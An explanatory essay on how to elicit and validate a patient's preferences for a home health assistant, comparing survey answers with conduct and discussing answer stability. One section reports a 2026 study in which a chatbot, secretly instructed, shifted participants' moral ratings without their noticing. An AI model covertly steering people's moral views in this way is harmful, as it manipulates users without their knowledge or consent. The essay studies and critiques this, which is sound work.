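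The results probably matched closely partly because the two tasks were so similar. Both survey respondents and voters judged applicants for citizenship, and the researchers compared the same attributes. The students in Ghent, by contrast, gave their opinions on human lives and then decided about mice. A tool for the home assistant will probably predict better if its questions describe the actual message, recipient and medicine than if they measure a general attitude to privacy.

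The benchmark consists of averages, however. If ten voters in a hundred approved an applicant in the survey but rejected her at the ballot box, and another ten did the opposite, the totals would match even though a fifth of the voters gave survey answers that didn't match their votes. The Swiss comparison therefore supports using imagined choices to predict what a population will do, but it is weaker evidence for using them to build one patient's profile. Even for populations, surveys miss some influences. Yamamoto told MIT News that real decisions have components "that don't exist in surveys".

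### When conduct is the wrong standard

The Swiss votes also show why it is not always desirable for survey answers to match conduct. According to MIT News, earlier research by Hainmueller and Hangartner found that applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 40 per cent less likely to get citizenship than otherwise identical applicants. A survey that reproduces the votes exactly will reproduce this gap too. If voters would be ashamed of the pattern when they saw it, their votes are a poor guide to what they value.

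People also fail to do things they endorse. The patient may sincerely want her doctor to know about missed insulin, then cancel the report because she feels embarrassed that evening. An assistant that learned only from her conduct would infer that she wants secrecy and stop offering the reports when she most needs them. Many people make arrangements in advance because they expect to be weak later, and a home assistant could be one such arrangement.

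Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend hypothetical dilemmas on a different ground. Few people will ever have to sacrifice one person to save five, but everyone judges those who do, and answers to hypothetical dilemmas show how people make those judgments. The argument applies directly to machines, because the patient and her family will judge the device's decision about whether to call her doctor, even though they will never have to make that decision in its place. Bostyn and Roets largely agree, and say they never meant to proclaim the death of such dilemmas.

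Still, a person's conduct is sometimes a better guide than her hypothetical answer. If the patient switched the reports off because each one led to a bill, she learned something the imagined case left out, and the designer should take her action seriously. Laboratory conditions, such as a 20-second timer and an experimenter in the room, also distort results. So neither the answer nor the act can be the standard in every case. When they conflict, the designer can show the patient both and ask which she stands by and why. If the assistant only needs to predict whether she will pick up the phone, her past conduct is enough.

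### Views that the interface creates

An answer can be stable and match conduct because the interface changed the person. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether chatbots can change people's moral judgements. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that talked about non-moral matters. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Participants rated the cases again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated them once more 14 to 16 days later.

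| Chatbot's aim | People | Average before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| A more lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No change (control) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes were significant in both directions and were still present after two weeks. The paper says they grew stronger, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly. It also describes some effects as very large, with standardized differences of up to 2. On the nine-point scale, ratings rose by about 1.5 points and fell by less than one. A measure that combines both directions gives a smaller effect at follow-up, 0.41 standard deviations.

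These results call for caution because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. A person who rates an act at 3 today, partly by chance, will probably rate it nearer to her usual level next time. This drift could be larger after two weeks, when she no longer remembers her first answer. The control cases started close to the middle, so they had little room to drift. The researchers report further analyses that rule this explanation out. A better test would choose the direction of persuasion at random, so that the chatbot sometimes pushed a high rating higher.

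The data also don't fully support the title's claim about moral values. Participants rated the same cases they had discussed, so the experiment doesn't show that they would judge new ones differently. A deeper shift in values might have changed how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoer, but those views showed no lasting change overall.

An interviewing program has no instructions to persuade, and Li and colleagues found no overall shift in participants after they talked with GPT-4. But that check used averages, which would have hidden much of the two-way change in Hong Kong. Participants also rated the persuading chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, so a designer cannot rely on respondents to notice that an interviewer is leading them.

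To test whether an interview changes people's answers, a designer can ask everyone a few key questions, give a random half the interview and the other half an unrelated task, then repeat the questions. Some people in both groups will answer differently the second time. If 14 in 100 do so after the unrelated task and 24 in 100 after the interview, then for about 10 people in 100 the interview probably changed an answer that would otherwise have stayed the same. Counting individual changes also catches shifts in opposite directions, which can cancel out in an average.

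Such changes are a concern when they come from the interviewer's wording or suggestions, but not every change is a fault. The four people who changed their minds while talking about kidneys may have reached better views, and making choices helps people discover what they prefer. Someone who changed her mind by thinking harder can usually say what she had overlooked, and should still hold her new view when another interviewer presents the opposite case.

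### Repeating questions and recording doubt

Repeating some questions is the remedy for unstable answers with the most direct evidence. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, a repeated question took 8.5 seconds on average, so repeating six would add less than a minute. Easy questions don't need repeating, because people almost never change their answers to them. If someone gives her usual answer to a hard question 86 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 95 per cent of the time, provided that the errors are independent. Asking on different days makes independence more likely, since a mood or headache can affect a whole session.

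Repeating a question won't produce a clear answer from a person who has none. If her answers split evenly over several sessions, the designer should record that she is torn or indifferent, and find out which. Taking the majority answer would hide her lack of a clear preference.

Asking people to confirm their choice seems to achieve little. In the second kidney study, a window showed participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials with the repeated pairs, but later contradicted their answers to the hard pairs far more often. Few of these contradictions can have been slips that people noticed at once.

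Designers could ask people how confident they are and use the ratings to decide which questions to repeat. The evidence for this is indirect, because the kidney experiments estimated difficulty from people's choices instead of asking how sure they were. Those estimates did predict which answers would change, and some interviewees said without being asked that they were unsure. Response time can be recorded without an extra question, but it is a weak substitute. People who took longer over the hard pairs gave only slightly less stable answers (a correlation of −0.16), and a slow answer may just mean that the person was interrupted. The program could ask for a rating only when its model predicts a close call, so that respondents don't have to rate answers they find obvious.

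### Showing the rule and letting people revise it

People can correct a model of their values if they see it in plain words, as the Delft students' participants did with their trees. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests showing people where their repeated answers conflict, but doesn't test the idea. The program might show the patient that she approved a report on Monday and rejected the same one on Thursday, then ask what made the difference. She may name a condition that belongs in the rule, such as her daughter's visit.

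A patient's approval of the rule fitted to her choices is weaker evidence than it seems. Boerstler and colleagues found that models of two different people predicted the same choice for about three-quarters of all pairs. A patient shown a stranger's rule would therefore agree with it most of the time and might accept it as her own. A designer can guard against this by showing her cases where her fitted rule and a typical stranger's rule disagree. If she agrees with the stranger's rule as often as with her own, the fitted rule has captured nothing personal. She should also state her own rule before she sees the program's, as Yun and colleagues recommend for inferred values.

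Designers also have to decide how much weight to give old answers. Some methods give recent choices more influence, which helps when people change their minds but makes random errors matter more. Others are built to tolerate random errors, but they respond more slowly to a real change. If the patient approved reports in eight sessions and rejected them in the last two, she may have changed her mind or had two bad days, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her. If she has changed her mind, a method that averages all ten answers will go on sending reports she no longer wants, but if she had two bad days, a method that favours recent answers will stop reports she still wants.

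The least steady participants became harder to predict within two weeks. A home assistant may stay with a patient for years, so it should let her change the rule at any time and ask about it again when her circumstances change, for instance after a new diagnosis. The best time to ask may be a day or two after the first real report has gone to her doctor. By then she will be judging an actual case, will know what the report led to, and will have had time to get over any embarrassment.
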